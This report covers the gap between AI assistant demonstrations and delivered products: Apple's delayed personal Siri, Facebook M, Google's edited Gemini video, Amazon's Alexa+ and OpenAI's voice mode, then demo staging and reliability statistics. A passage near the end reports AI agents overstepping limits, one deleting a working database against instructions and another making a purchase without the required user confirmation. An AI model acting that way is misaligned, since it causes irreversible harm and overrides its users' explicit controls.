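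Nobody outside Apple can determine how close the prototype was to working. 9to5Mac asked how many takes the film had needed, and when a feature that works less well than its makers would like fails so often that it essentially doesn't work. Uncut footage would help a great deal, and a live demonstration in June 2024 would have too, even of the flight question alone. Gruber's inference from the lack of one is reasonable, though a company might also avoid a live demonstration of software that works two times in three, because it could fail in front of the press.

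Gruber also charged, more seriously, that Apple "pitched a story that wasn't true" and that some people inside the company surely knew it. Federighi defended the film as a record of software that ran, but this only partly answers Gruber, who also objected to the promise that customers would soon have it. On that promise, Federighi said Apple had thought it could make the features reliable in time and was wrong. This is plausible, given the planning fallacy, but he was an executive defending his company. Walker's complaint about the marketing department suggests that Apple was advertising the features while the people building them knew they were unfinished, but it does not show what those who approved the commercials had been told.

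### Replacing the first design

Federighi explained the engineering problem more fully in a second interview that June. He said Apple had built the features on an architecture, or overall software design, called V1, whose limitations kept the team from reaching the quality customers expected. In spring 2025, Apple therefore decided to move the features to V2, a second architecture it was still developing.

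Siri also got a new leader in 2025, Mike Rockwell, who had led development of Apple's Vision Pro headset. In June 2026 he told reporters that Apple had torn Siri "to the ground" and rebuilt it, according to *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026). The Keyword (2026) describes the rebuilt Siri as a unified system based on a large language model.

Apple also got help from Google, a competitor. The new Siri runs on models based on Google's Gemini, but it is not the Gemini assistant itself, as Christoffel notes. 9to5Mac also credits the partnership with Google for the more capable assistant. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) did not mention Google and referred only to "Apple Foundation Models".

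These models interpret a request either on the device or on Apple's servers. The servers use a system called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says keeps the data from everyone, including Apple. The system orchestrator connects Siri to the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the user's content, and to the App Toolbox, which gives Siri access to actions in apps. Both work entirely on the device. A request to find a hotel confirmation number relies mainly on the index, while a request to add a recipe to a note also needs an action.

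Apple's 2024 announcement emphasised models that run on the device, with servers for harder requests. Servers now handle most requests, at least on a Mac. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica found that most Siri requests fail when the computer is offline (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*).

Apple discarded the design of its 2024 prototype and built another, with models that did not exist when it made the film. The eventual success of the features therefore shows that the idea was sound and the abilities were possible, but not that Apple was close to delivering them in June 2024. Federighi's account of V1 suggests that it wasn't close.

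### The release of September 2026

Apple called the new version Siri AI. Developers could test it from 8 June 2026, and the public release followed on 14 September. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant, is finally* (2026) reprints much of the announcement, in which Apple describes the release as a beta in English. People who prefer the old assistant can switch back to "Siri Classic".

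The release covered the phones Apple had named in 2024. Siri AI works on the iPhone 15 Pro, every iPhone 16 and later models, and on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or newer. Customers who bought an iPhone 16 for its personal Siri could therefore use the feature on that phone, about two years after buying it. The most expressive voices and the improved dictation need newer or more powerful devices.

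French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish followed on 26 October. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's plan to add four more languages by the end of the year, including Turkish and Vietnamese. Siri AI was still missing from iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union, although in June Apple had expected watch owners there to get it. Apple had also ruled out a release in China until it dealt with regulatory requirements.

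In 2024, Apple described Apple Intelligence as free. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) reported that Siri AI would have caps on daily use and that Apple planned to offer paid access.

The new version also went beyond the original promise. According to Bloomberg, Apple was planning in March 2025 to release the delayed features first and a more conversational Siri in 2027. Siri AI includes the delayed features and also lets users ask follow-up questions, get answers from the web and return to old conversations in a dedicated app.

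### What reviewers found

*We Tried The New Siri Beta* (Wirth, 2026) made the most direct comparison with the 2024 presentation. Wirth used the developers' version in June and asked complex questions like those Apple had shown. Siri found Wirth's Japanese homework by translating a conversation with a tutor. It recognised a keyboard in photos and worked out roughly when Wirth had bought it. When asked whether Wirth had visited the place that inspired the film *Spirited Away*, it brought up pictures from a trip to Taiwan. Wirth judged it "effectively on par" with the 2024 demonstration, but also met plenty of misunderstandings, bugs and irrelevant answers. Wirth assumed Apple would fix most of these by September.

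A Cult of Mac reviewer repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's 2026 presentation with personal data, and nearly all of the tests went as well as Apple's own. This is useful because Apple did not choose the data, but the reviewer used the same types of request as Apple, so the tests stay close to what Federighi called the beaten path.

Siri's results were more mixed on requests that Apple had not chosen. In *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, describes trying questions from a 2010 demonstration of the original Siri. He reports that the new version flawlessly found a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, which the old one had never managed to do. But it was inconsistent when he asked for a table for two at a particular restaurant. On some attempts Siri said it couldn't make the booking and offered to add it to the calendar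 or call the restaurant, but on others it responded differently.

Onscreen awareness "mostly worked" for a reviewer at Techlicious. When the reviewer asked Siri to translate a LinkedIn profile written largely in Mandarin, it offered a button to open the text in Apple's Translate app instead of translating it directly. The reviewer had not caught Siri inventing an answer. When Siri could not find something, it said so, which is much safer than confidently giving a wrong arrival time.

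Siri can also see what is on the screen but can't press buttons or move through an app the way a person does, as the blogger bzamayo explains in *The New Siri AI*. If a request falls outside the actions that apps have made available, Siri refuses and often lists the steps for the user. Some competing agents on the Mac will move the mouse until they finish the job. Apple did not promise this ability in 2024, so its absence is a weakness compared with rivals but not part of the delivery gap.

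Support for other companies' apps is part of the gap. In July, Federico Viticci complained in MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* that it was missing, and said he often broke the test version. At the September release, Siri could send a WhatsApp message or play an Audible book, but the old Siri could already do both. Apple said drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook or searching for homework in the note-taking app Notability would come "soon". Other companies have to do some of this work, because Siri can search an app's content only if its developer connects it to Spotlight.

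By then Viticci had come to like the assistant. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) wrote that Siri could use personal information and work inside iPhone apps in ways no outside assistant could match, and that it largely worked, if not always perfectly. Viticci still found the underlying models weaker than the competition and would not give up ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. Stern, who had asked Federighi whether the 2024 features were vaporware, spent a week with the new Siri and judged it very good, according to Sparks (2026) in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*.

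These reviews are good evidence that the promised abilities exist and that ordinary owners can use them on their own data, which nobody outside Apple could do in 2024. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because the reviewers describe impressions and individual requests rather than success rates. Their results therefore can't be compared with Walker's figure of two-thirds to 80%. Apple gave no success rate when it announced Siri AI.

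### Promise and delivery compared

| Item | What Apple promised in June 2024 | What users got from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Autumn 2024 for the first features, others "over the course of the next year" | 14 September 2026 |
| Status | Beta | Beta |
| Personal context | Finds details in messages and email, and combines them with live information | Searches messages, email, photos and more; reviewers were mostly impressed but met mistakes |
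| Onscreen awareness | Acts on what the user is looking at, in more apps over time | Released; mostly worked, sometimes with an extra step |
| App actions | Hundreds of new actions in Apple's and other companies' apps | Many actions in Apple's apps; several new ones in other companies' apps still to come |
| Devices | iPhone 15 Pro; iPads and Macs with M1 or later | The same devices and newer ones |
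| Languages | US English first, others over the next year | English first, five more languages in October |
| Places | No exclusions named | Not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the EU; not in China |
| Price | Free | Daily caps, with paid access planned |
| Reliability | No figure | No figure |

The personal Siri was released 27 months after it was announced, but the delay was shorter than that because Apple had given itself "the next year" to deliver the later features. Siri was about 15 months late if that year began with the announcement, or about a year late if it began with the first release of Apple Intelligence in autumn 2024. It met Apple's revised promise of a 2026 release.

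Apple's June 2026 announcement left out the example of the mother's flight. It instead described Siri finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email, which is easier because the answer is already on the phone and does not change. By September Apple was again describing a request with several steps, in which a user asks what a relative suggested doing on an upcoming visit. Siri finds a message suggesting that they bake a family recipe, gets the instructions from an old email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list.

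Apple was still adding to Siri AI that autumn. In early November, Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) reported major new features for the Safari browser in a test version for developers. This time developers could try the features before Apple offered them to the public.

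## How common is the gap among other assistants?

Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI have also shown assistants that most customers could not yet use, and Google did so again with a video in 2023. Facebook tested its assistant for more than two years and then closed it. Amazon took more than 28 months to bring its new Alexa to everyone in the United States, while OpenAI began testing its new voice mode only about a month later than planned. The problem is not limited to one company, but famous cases can't show how common it is, because people rarely write about features that arrive on time.

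### Facebook M

Facebook began testing M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, on 26 August 2015. According to *Meet M, Facebook’s personal assistant that lives inside Messenger* (Kokalitcheva, 2015), David Marcus, the head of Messenger, announced the test in a Facebook post. He wrote that M, unlike its rivals, could "actually complete tasks on your behalf". *Facebook adding virtual assistant to Messenger app* (2015) quotes the list of tasks, which were buying things, having gifts delivered, and booking restaurants, travel and appointments.

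M could attempt so much because it had human help, which Facebook disclosed from the start. Marcus described M as artificial intelligence "trained and supervised by people". The Star's *Facebook testing personal digital assistant inside Messenger* (2015) contrasts M with Siri and its competitors, which relied entirely on technology. Google was less open three years later, when Pichai played the Duplex calls without mentioning the operators. Still, M's users could not easily tell whether a person or the software had handled a request. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook’s new personal assistant*, the staff, known as "M trainers", were supposed to behave no differently from a computer.

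The same article warned that the trainers made M much more expensive to run than Siri, and that the cost could rise sharply as more people used it. Quartz reports that only about 2,000 people in California could ever use M. Messenger had 700 million users when the test began, so a full release would have raised the same staffing problem that Gruber later saw in Duplex.

Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018 without the wider release it had planned. It kept only an automated feature that suggested making a plan or a payment during a chat. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) quotes the company's explanation that it had launched the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant". The original announcement did call M a test, but a company also has reason to describe an abandoned product this way. M worked, but only a few of the people who read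 the announcement ever got to use it.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023, Google published "Hands-on with Gemini", a video advertising its new Gemini models. It appeared to show a person talking with an assistant that could hear and see. The person drew a duck, played rock, paper, scissors, and shuffled three cups with a ball under one of them, and Gemini seemed to follow it all in real time.

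The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google confirmed its staff had given Gemini still images from the footage and typed questions, rather than video and sound. When the person in the video squeezes a rubber duck, the assistant seems to work out from the squeak what the duck is made of. Google's staff had actually given Gemini a picture of the duck and told it in writing that the duck squeaked.

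Google explained some of its methods in a post published the same day, Chen (2023), *How it’s Made*. The post shows how much the typed questions helped Gemini. Shown only a picture of a fist, Gemini described someone knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when it was given pictures of all three hand positions together and the words "Hint: it's a game".

The cup trick also became easier. Chen first told Gemini where the ball was, then gave it two worked examples, each with pictures of a swap, the numbers of the cups involved and the ball's new position. Gemini only had to identify the third swap and update the ball's position. This still requires interpreting images and applying a rule, but it is far simpler than following a ball through continuous movement. Chen acknowledged that Gemini did not always succeed and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors.

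In another scene, the person puts down a map and asks for a game idea, and the assistant seems to invent a game in which the player points at countries. The post shows that Google's staff had written the rules and supplied examples of a right and a wrong guess. Gemini then produced clues and judged where the person was pointing.

Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice-president in charge of Assistant and the chatbot Bard, defended the video five days later. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) quotes her as calling it "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. She added that Google had shortened parts of it and had told viewers so. The answers may all have been genuine, but her defence misses the main complaint, which is that the video impressed people by seeming to show live conversation about moving pictures, when Gemini was working from typed text and stills. The video's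 description told viewers that the replies were faster than in real life, but they had to find the separate post to learn about the text and stills.

Google began releasing that ability in March 2025, 15 months after the video, by letting people talk with Gemini about whatever their phone's camera or screen showed (Sheth, *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*, 2025). In April, every owner of a Pixel 9 or Samsung Galaxy S25 could use the feature free, while people with other Android phones needed a subscription. Google soon dropped that requirement, and by 30 May the feature was free on Android phones and iPhones, according to heise online's *Android and iPhones* (2025).

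Google was at fault for how the video presented what Gemini could already do. It did not miss a deadline, because the video gave no date for live conversation. A caption saying that Gemini was answering typed questions about photographs would have fixed most of the problem, though the video would probably have impressed far fewer people.

### Amazon's new Alexa

Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a large language model on 20 September 2023, at an event for reporters and employees. Dave Limp, then head of the company's devices division, chatted with it on stage about American football. He paused several times to address the audience and then resumed without repeating the word "Alexa". Alexa also wrote a message reminding his friends to watch a game. Amazon (2023) told customers in the United States that they would "soon" get a free preview on Echo speakers they already owned,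 including the first model from 2014.

Amazon did not widely release the version it previewed. Nine months after the preview, *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) drew on interviews with more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa. One said the new version "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria" for release. Like other language models, it made things up and sometimes produced offensive text.

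The older Alexa used a collection of small models and thousands of handwritten rules to turn short commands into actions. People had learned to speak to it in commands, so Amazon had few recordings of natural conversation, and its researchers had to invent dialogues to train the new model. The new model also had to operate lights, thermostats and other companies' services through software interfaces that accept only correctly worded instructions. A lamp will not turn on, for example, if the model gets the lamp's name wrong. One former scientist told Goldman that the model was "not consistent enough" for this.

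Amazon knew about this problem when it gave the demonstration. Its speakers called connecting language models to the real world incredibly difficult, but said their team had made progress. Former employees told Goldman that executives were overconfident and set impossible deadlines, and some of the staff building the new Alexa did not know what the company intended to launch. These accounts suggest misjudgement more than deceit. However, the former employees were anonymous, and an Amazon spokeswoman called their information dated. She also denied that Alexa had lost out to other projects.

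Amazon announced the product again on 26 February 2025, under the name Alexa+. Fortune (2025) reported that it would cost $20 a month, or be free for Amazon Prime subscribers, and that a limited number of customers would get it in March. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus makes an Apple Intelligence-esque debut with numerous missing features* (2025) reported that early access began for a small number of users on 31 March, the last day of the promised month.

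That first version did much less than the demonstrations had shown. Engadget's *Alexa+ is out, but missing a lot of features Amazon demoed* reports, citing internal documents seen by The Washington Post, that users could not yet order a takeaway through Grubhub or groceries, get ideas for presents, or have Alexa make up stories for children. Alexa could not recognise family members by camera to remind them of their chores, and there was no version for web browsers. Amazon said these features did not yet meet its standards for public release. Alexa+ also required an Echo with a screen, although Amazon had promised in 2023 that every model would get the new abilities. Users could, however, order an Uber, identify objects and draft emails.

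Another reason for the repeated delays, according to Fortune (2025), was the time Alexa took to answer or complete an action. Slowness matters more for a speaker than for a chatbot, since people expect a light to come on as soon as they ask.

Alexa+ became available to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). By then tens of millions of people had joined the early access programme. Amazon (2026) describes an entirely new architecture that uses its own Nova models and models from the AI company Anthropic. Customers could now order takeaways and use Alexa in a browser, which they couldn't do at first. Prime members paid nothing extra, while others could use a free text version or pay $19.99 a month for the full version. Like Apple, Amazon eventually used a different design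 to deliver what it had shown.

In late October 2026, Amazon (2026) wrote that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and were talking to Alexa two to three times as much as before. The new Alexa is clearly a real and popular product, but these figures don't show how often it succeeds, because people also talk to Alexa more when they have to repeat a failed request.

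### OpenAI's voice mode

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT and the model behind it, GPT-4o. In the demonstrations, the assistant sang, read stories dramatically and calmed a nervous speaker. But Fortune (2024) reports that the sound often cut out, and that after helping a researcher with algebra, the assistant remarked in a flirtatious voice on what he was wearing. These lapses probably helped OpenAI's credibility, because a company would have cut them from edited footage.

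OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* said the company planned to release an "alpha", an early test version, of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks", and that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get early access as it was released more widely. Fortune's article left out the word "alpha" and reported that the voice mode would be available to Plus users in the coming weeks. A subscriber who read only the article could reasonably have expected every subscriber to get a finished feature, which OpenAI had not promised.

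On 25 June, OpenAI postponed the test. It had planned to start with a small group in late June but needed another month, according to its statement in 9to5Google (2024). It was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content and preparing its computers to serve millions of people without slowing the conversation. A stage demonstration requires neither, because the presenters choose what to ask and only one conversation is running.

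The test began at the end of July, about eleven weeks after the demonstration. Axios (2024) reports that a small number of Plus subscribers got access, and that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had been trying to make the model misbehave. OpenAI hoped to include all subscribers by the autumn.

ChatGPT's live video and screen sharing followed a separate timetable. OpenAI showed both in May but described real-time video only as something for "the future". In June it still gave no date, VentureBeat reported. Both features later became available.

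OpenAI has since replaced this voice mode with GPT-Live. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the older system had worked in rigid turns. It waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a short pause or a background noise for the end of a sentence and interrupt. GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time. But it launched without live video or screen sharing, so people who wanted those had to go back to an older voice mode.

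### Why famous cases mislead

Engadget's article about Alexa+ opens by claiming that AI tools reliably launch without most of their promised features, citing Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and Alexa+. All three may be fair examples, but they came to mind because something was missing. Critics could add Humane's AI Pin and Rabbit's R1, two gadgets built around an assistant, or Cognition's coding agent Devin, which became notorious for doing less than people had expected. Even then, the list wouldn't show how common the gap is, because it would leave out any assistants that delivered what was promised.

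Statisticians call this selection bias. Suppose companies announce 100 features and deliver 80 on time and 20 late. Journalists write about 15 of the late ones but only 4 of the on-time ones, since there is little to report when a company does what it promised. Someone who searches the news will find 19 features, 15 of them late, and may conclude that 79% of features are late, when the true figure is 20%.

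News coverage can also understate the problem. If a company never mentions a minor feature again, most people forget that it was promised, so it doesn't appear in anyone's list of failures. M is on record partly because Facebook announced its closure. We therefore can't assume that news coverage exaggerates the problem by some fixed amount.

The cases in this report have the same weakness. Duplex, the personal Siri, M, the Gemini video and Alexa are all here because people argued about them. They help explain how a delivery gap arises, but they can't be used to estimate how many announcements lead to one.

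### Six features from spring 2024

A fairer method is to start with everything a company announced, including the dull features, rather than with the features that disappointed. The table applies this method to two events as a small test: OpenAI's in May 2024 and Apple's in June. It counts the personal Siri as a single feature.

| Feature | Announced for | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
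| GPT-4o for text and images in ChatGPT | The same day | Release began that day | On time |
| ChatGPT app for Mac | Plus subscribers that day, others "in the coming weeks" | Open to everyone on 25 June | On time |
| First test of the new ChatGPT voice | "In the coming weeks", with late June as the target | End of July | A month late |
| Live video conversations with ChatGPT | "In the future" | Released later | No date to miss |
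| Typing to Siri, and help with Apple products | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2024 | On time |
| Personal Siri | Within "the next year" | September 2026 | At least a year late, and narrower at first |

All six eventually reached users. Three arrived on time, two were late, and one had no date. The date for the Mac app comes from OODA Loop, which noted that OpenAI opened the app to everyone on the day it postponed the voice test. Almost all the coverage was about the voice test's delay.

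Two of the five features with dates were late, which is 40%, but this figure is nearly useless as an estimate for the whole industry. The five are not a random sample, since they come from two companies in one season. Even if they were, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%. The list also leaves out other tools the two companies announced, including a Windows app for ChatGPT, and Google's own conference that May.

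The percentage also depends on how features are counted. Apple promised three abilities for the personal Siri, and if each were counted separately, four of seven features would be late, or 57%. A generous reader might accept eleven weeks as "the coming weeks" and count the voice test as on time, which would leave one late feature in five, or 20%. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Anyone making a larger count would need to set such rules before looking up the results, because otherwise they could easily pick the rules that gave the answer they expected.

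The list shows that a single event can mix features that arrive on time with very late ones, so a company's reputation is a poor guide to any particular promise. Readiness and difficulty may explain the difference. GPT-4o's text features and the Mac app were already reaching some customers on the day OpenAI announced them, which left little time for anything to go wrong. The two late features required more of the software, since ChatGPT had to hold a spoken conversation without delay and Siri had to search a person's private data and act on what it found. Five features are too few to prove that ambitious ones usually run late, but Alexa followed the same pattern, as it could order an Uber in its first public test but could not yet order dinner.

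## How can a demonstration succeed when the product is not ready?

A demonstration can succeed long before the product is ready because the software has to work only once, in conditions the presenter chose. Customers make their own requests, with their own data, in many different places. Even if the presenter faked nothing, the software may still fail at most requests other than those the audience saw.

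### What the presenter controls

Choosing the right requests probably helps most. A team that has tested an assistant for months knows which requests it handles well and how to word them. *More than Machines?*, a book about how people present robots, describes live demonstrations in which engineers tell test users which commands to give, or even train them to speak in a tone that the robot understands easily. Big commercial demonstrations often follow a word-for-word script. Controlling the requests in these ways hides failures on unusual requests and on common ones that people phrase in their own way.

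With prepared data, an assistant can succeed without having to choose between plausible answers, which is much of the difficulty in real use. Suppose a presenter asks an assistant to send the latest invoice to Maria. The demonstration phone has one contact named Maria and one invoice, but a customer's phone may have four Marias, two versions of the invoice and a message from an accountant saying to ignore the second.

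Demonstrating a product on a known device and network, in a known room, hides faults that other surroundings would cause. In *The Problem with Product Demos*, Ladner gives the example of Apple's first iPhone demonstration, where the phone's signal was so unreliable that Apple programmed the screen to show a constant number of signal bars. Apple still released the phone within months, so a staged detail doesn't prove that a product is far from release.

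Perriam (2018), in a thesis on digital demonstrations, describes a system used at a Dutch bus station, a place its makers could not control. Microphones meant to detect aggressive noises set off an alarm in the control room. They reacted to so many harmless sounds that staff wasted time on false alarms and paid less attention to the security cameras. Eventually the staff tinkered with the device to quieten or disable it.

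Repeated takes hide how often the software fails. One widely shared video showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, but critics pointed out that the hand apparently succeeded in only 20% of trials.

A demonstration video can hide how slow a product is by shortening the waits. In 2010 a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, released a video of a robot folding towels, played at 50 times its real speed. The robot took 20 minutes to fold a towel, but viewers saw it finish in 24 seconds. *More than Machines?* notes that such videos usually state the speed somewhere, though viewers still find it hard to picture the real pace. The wait can determine whether a booking assistant is worth using, because a user who waits four minutes for it to book a table could have phoned the restaurant instead.

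A person standing by hides failures that the software can't recover from alone. Helpers may correct the program from behind a partition during a live show, or steer the machine from outside the camera's view. According to the same book, people remotely controlled most of the robots in Boston Dynamics' famous videos, although the robots seemed to act on their own.

Presenters can combine these controls, as Google did when it used still pictures, written hints and shortened waits in its Gemini video.

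### Demonstrations as theatre

Wally Smith, who interviewed people experienced in demonstrating business software, gave a more sympathetic account in 2009. As Perriam explains, Smith compared these demonstrators to a vacuum cleaner salesman in a customer's home. Both the salesman and the householder understand that he is showing how somebody would clean the floor rather than really cleaning it. Smith called this a "theatre of use", in which the audience sees "a presentable copy of the messy private experiment". Everyone accepts some artifice, and the audience learns how the product might fit into their own work.

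The comparison is fair as long as the product exists and the customer can try it. A householder can empty an ashtray onto the carpet and ask the salesman to clean it up, but someone watching a keynote can't test the product. Catelijne Coopmans, who worked for a medical imaging company while studying it, observed that the company altered some demonstrations to conceal that certain features did not exist yet or were not good enough. Smith's account fits this case less well, because there was no messy original to copy when a feature did not exist.

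In 1988, Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished between an experiment and a public display. Researchers run an experiment because they don't know what will happen, while the organisers of a display arrange it so that an audience will see a particular result they already expect.

Collins's example was a 1984 crash in which Britain's electricity generating board drove a diesel train at 100 miles an hour into one of the flasks it used to transport spent nuclear fuel. Discover reports that 1,500 guests watched from a distance and that the flask lost only 0.26 of its 100 pounds of pressure. Millions saw the crash on television. According to Collins and Pinch (2002) in *Crash!*, Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything.

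The flask survived, but IFLScience points out that engineers learned little from the crash that they couldn't have learned from ordinary tests. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch argue that such crashes support less definite conclusions about safety than they appear to. Their phrase "distance lends enchantment" describes how technical questions look simpler to people further from them. A specialist might ask about other angles of impact or a long fire, while television viewers saw a wrecked train beside an intact flask. Similarly, an engineer who has watched an assistant fail a hundred times will draw a different conclusion from its one filmed success than a customer will.

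### The Wizard of Oz method

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden researcher plays the part of the software. The name comes from the story of a great wizard who turns out to be an ordinary man working a machine from behind a curtain. Suppose a team wants to build an assistant that changes train tickets. A participant speaks to what appears to be a finished program, while a researcher in another room listens and picks replies from a prepared list, perhaps after a short delay like the one the software would need. These limits matter because a researcher who improvised freely would create a conversation that the software could never match. The team then studies what people asked for, which words they used and where they got stuck, and can change the design before spending months on code. If the researchers concealed their part, they should explain it when the session ends.

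*Working Artefacts* (Suchman, Trigg and Blomberg, 2002) describes a prototype as an exploratory technology that helps bring together the interests and working practices of developers and users. A simulated assistant operated by a hidden researcher can do this well, but the session provides no evidence that software could do the researcher's job.

The method becomes misleading when someone relies on the session as proof of automation. A customer, for example, may share private messages believing that nobody will read them. *More than Machines?* cites a report that employees of x.ai, a company that offered automated office assistance, did the work themselves and that the company required them to write in a "robotic" way so that users would think they were dealing with AI. Researchers in a design study know who is answering and use the results to decide what to build, whereas x.ai's users were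 already relying on the service.

### How much can a few successes prove?

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 70% of tries, and the result of one try does not affect the chances of the next. A team that films five takes has about a 99.8% chance of getting at least one good take (1 − 0.3⁵), but a customer who uses the assistant five times has about a 17% chance that it succeeds every time (0.7⁵).

Long tasks are even harder. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To finish the task in 99% of tries, the assistant would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make about one mistake in every 2,000 steps. A presenter can avoid some of this by starting with the right app open and the account already signed in, so the audience sees only the last few steps.

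A viewer has to infer the unknown success rate from the successes shown. Suppose an assistant makes two attempts, not chosen for their results, and both succeed. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is p², which falls to 5% when p is about 0.22. At 95% confidence, the two successes therefore rule out only success rates below about 22%. This limit is one-sided; the usual two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction, starts at about 16%.

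Successful demonstrations are weaker evidence of reliability when the company chooses which ones to show. An assistant that works one time in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least twice in 50 tries, so a team that kept trying could get two perfect recordings. Google chose which Duplex calls to play, so viewers couldn't infer even a 22% success rate from them.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more evidence than one successful demonstration. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, just under 5%, of getting through 299 tries without a failure. A team therefore needs about 300 tries without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one try fails, it needs about 470 in total. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a failure. The tries must also be a fair sample of what customers ask, since 300 successes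 with the same request on the same phone are little evidence of how the assistant handles other requests.

### When errors are related

Errors are often not independent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails at particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. For example, two assistants could both succeed 70% of the time, one failing at random and the other always succeeding at seven of ten kinds of request and always failing at the other three.

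Filming five takes helps greatly if the assistant fails at random, but not if it always fails at the same requests. In the second case, a presenter who knows the assistant's weaknesses can pick a request that works and needs only one take, so even a single uncut take can mislead if the presenter chose the request. Customers may find this second kind of assistant easier to live with, though, because they can learn what not to ask.

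Related errors also change the result for long tasks. If each of 20 steps succeeds in 98% of runs, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 60% to 98% of the time. The success rate is 98% if every failure has the same cause, such as a lost connection that ruins all 20 steps in the same 2% of runs. It falls to 60% if no two failures happen in the same run. If the steps fail independently, the rate is 67%, near the bottom of this range.

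An agent that corrects itself can do much better. If it repairs half its mistakes, the failure rate for each step falls from 2% to 1%, and the 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, the success rate rises to 96%. But checking takes time, and an agent can repair only mistakes that it detects and can still undo. For example, it can correct a wrong date in an email only before sending it.

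### Why the last part of the work is long

Developers see common failures every day, so they can usually fix them quickly. Failures on rare requests are harder to find. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a certain kind. A tester who tries 100 varied requests a day will try that kind about once in 100 days. If a million customers each make five requests a day, they will make that kind of request about 500 times a day. There are also many kinds of rare request, so an assistant that handles all the common ones may still disappoint people regularly.

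An agent also has to work with other companies' apps, which can change without warning. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing agents with tools that respond too late or return garbled answers, and with harmless changes such as a new date format or reordered database columns. A person would hardly notice these changes, but they may make an agent fail. On the day of a demonstration, the presenter can make sure that every app is in the state the team tested.

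Privacy makes failures harder to study. Developers normally learn from records of what went wrong, but a company that has promised not to look at its customers' messages can't read the ones that confused its assistant. It has to rely on data that is invented or comes from volunteers and its own staff, which may not include the unusual cases that cause failures.

Cost hardly matters when one presenter makes one request. If 100 million customers make five requests a day and each costs one cent to answer, the company spends $5 million a day. It may then switch to a smaller, cheaper model, which can make mistakes that the larger one avoided. Extra checks involve a similar tradeoff because they make the assistant more reliable but slower. Cost and delay can also vary between runs of the same task.

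Some errors can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide such cases. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but otherwise causes a catastrophe would still have an excellent average. Developers can add confirmation steps and spending limits, but they have to decide where these belong and test that the agent can't get around them.

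### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, called this last part of the work a "march of nines" when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. The second nine is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. Karpathy said that every nine takes the same amount of work, and estimated that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there.

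That comes to 20 to 30 months per nine. But Karpathy was recalling the number from memory and said he wasn't sure of it, so his estimate doesn't prove that each nine took equally long.

The amount of testing, at least, does not stay constant, because each further nine of reliability takes about ten times as many tries to confirm. Confirming 99% takes about 300 tries, 99.9% about 3,000 and 99.99% about 30,000. A company with millions of customers can collect that many tries in minutes if it can tell which ones failed, but a small team can't do so before release. Karpathy's rule is therefore more plausible for a product that people already use than for one still in the laboratory.

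Progress can also come in jumps. Apple replaced Siri's whole design, and Google moved its calling service from specially trained models to general ones. Such changes can remove many kinds of failure at once or introduce new ones, so past progress may be a poor guide to how long the next nine of reliability will take.

Patel questioned whether self-driving cars were a good comparison, because much of the work on them went into teaching a machine to perceive its surroundings and cope with unfamiliar situations, whereas language models already have some common sense. He added that running another copy of a model is much cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost and expected software to spread faster because it is far easier to change than anything physical. He was less convinced about common sense, because the models of the time still made many mistakes. Today's models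 are considerably stronger, which weakens that part of his reply, but developers still have to test assistants with other companies' apps and prevent mistakes that can't be undone.

The share of Duplex calls in which the software needed human help fell from about 20% in June 2018 to 15% in May 2019. At that pace, a tenfold reduction, or one additional "nine" of reliability, would take more than seven years. But Google said it was not trying aggressively to remove people from the process, so these figures can't show how quickly Duplex could have improved.

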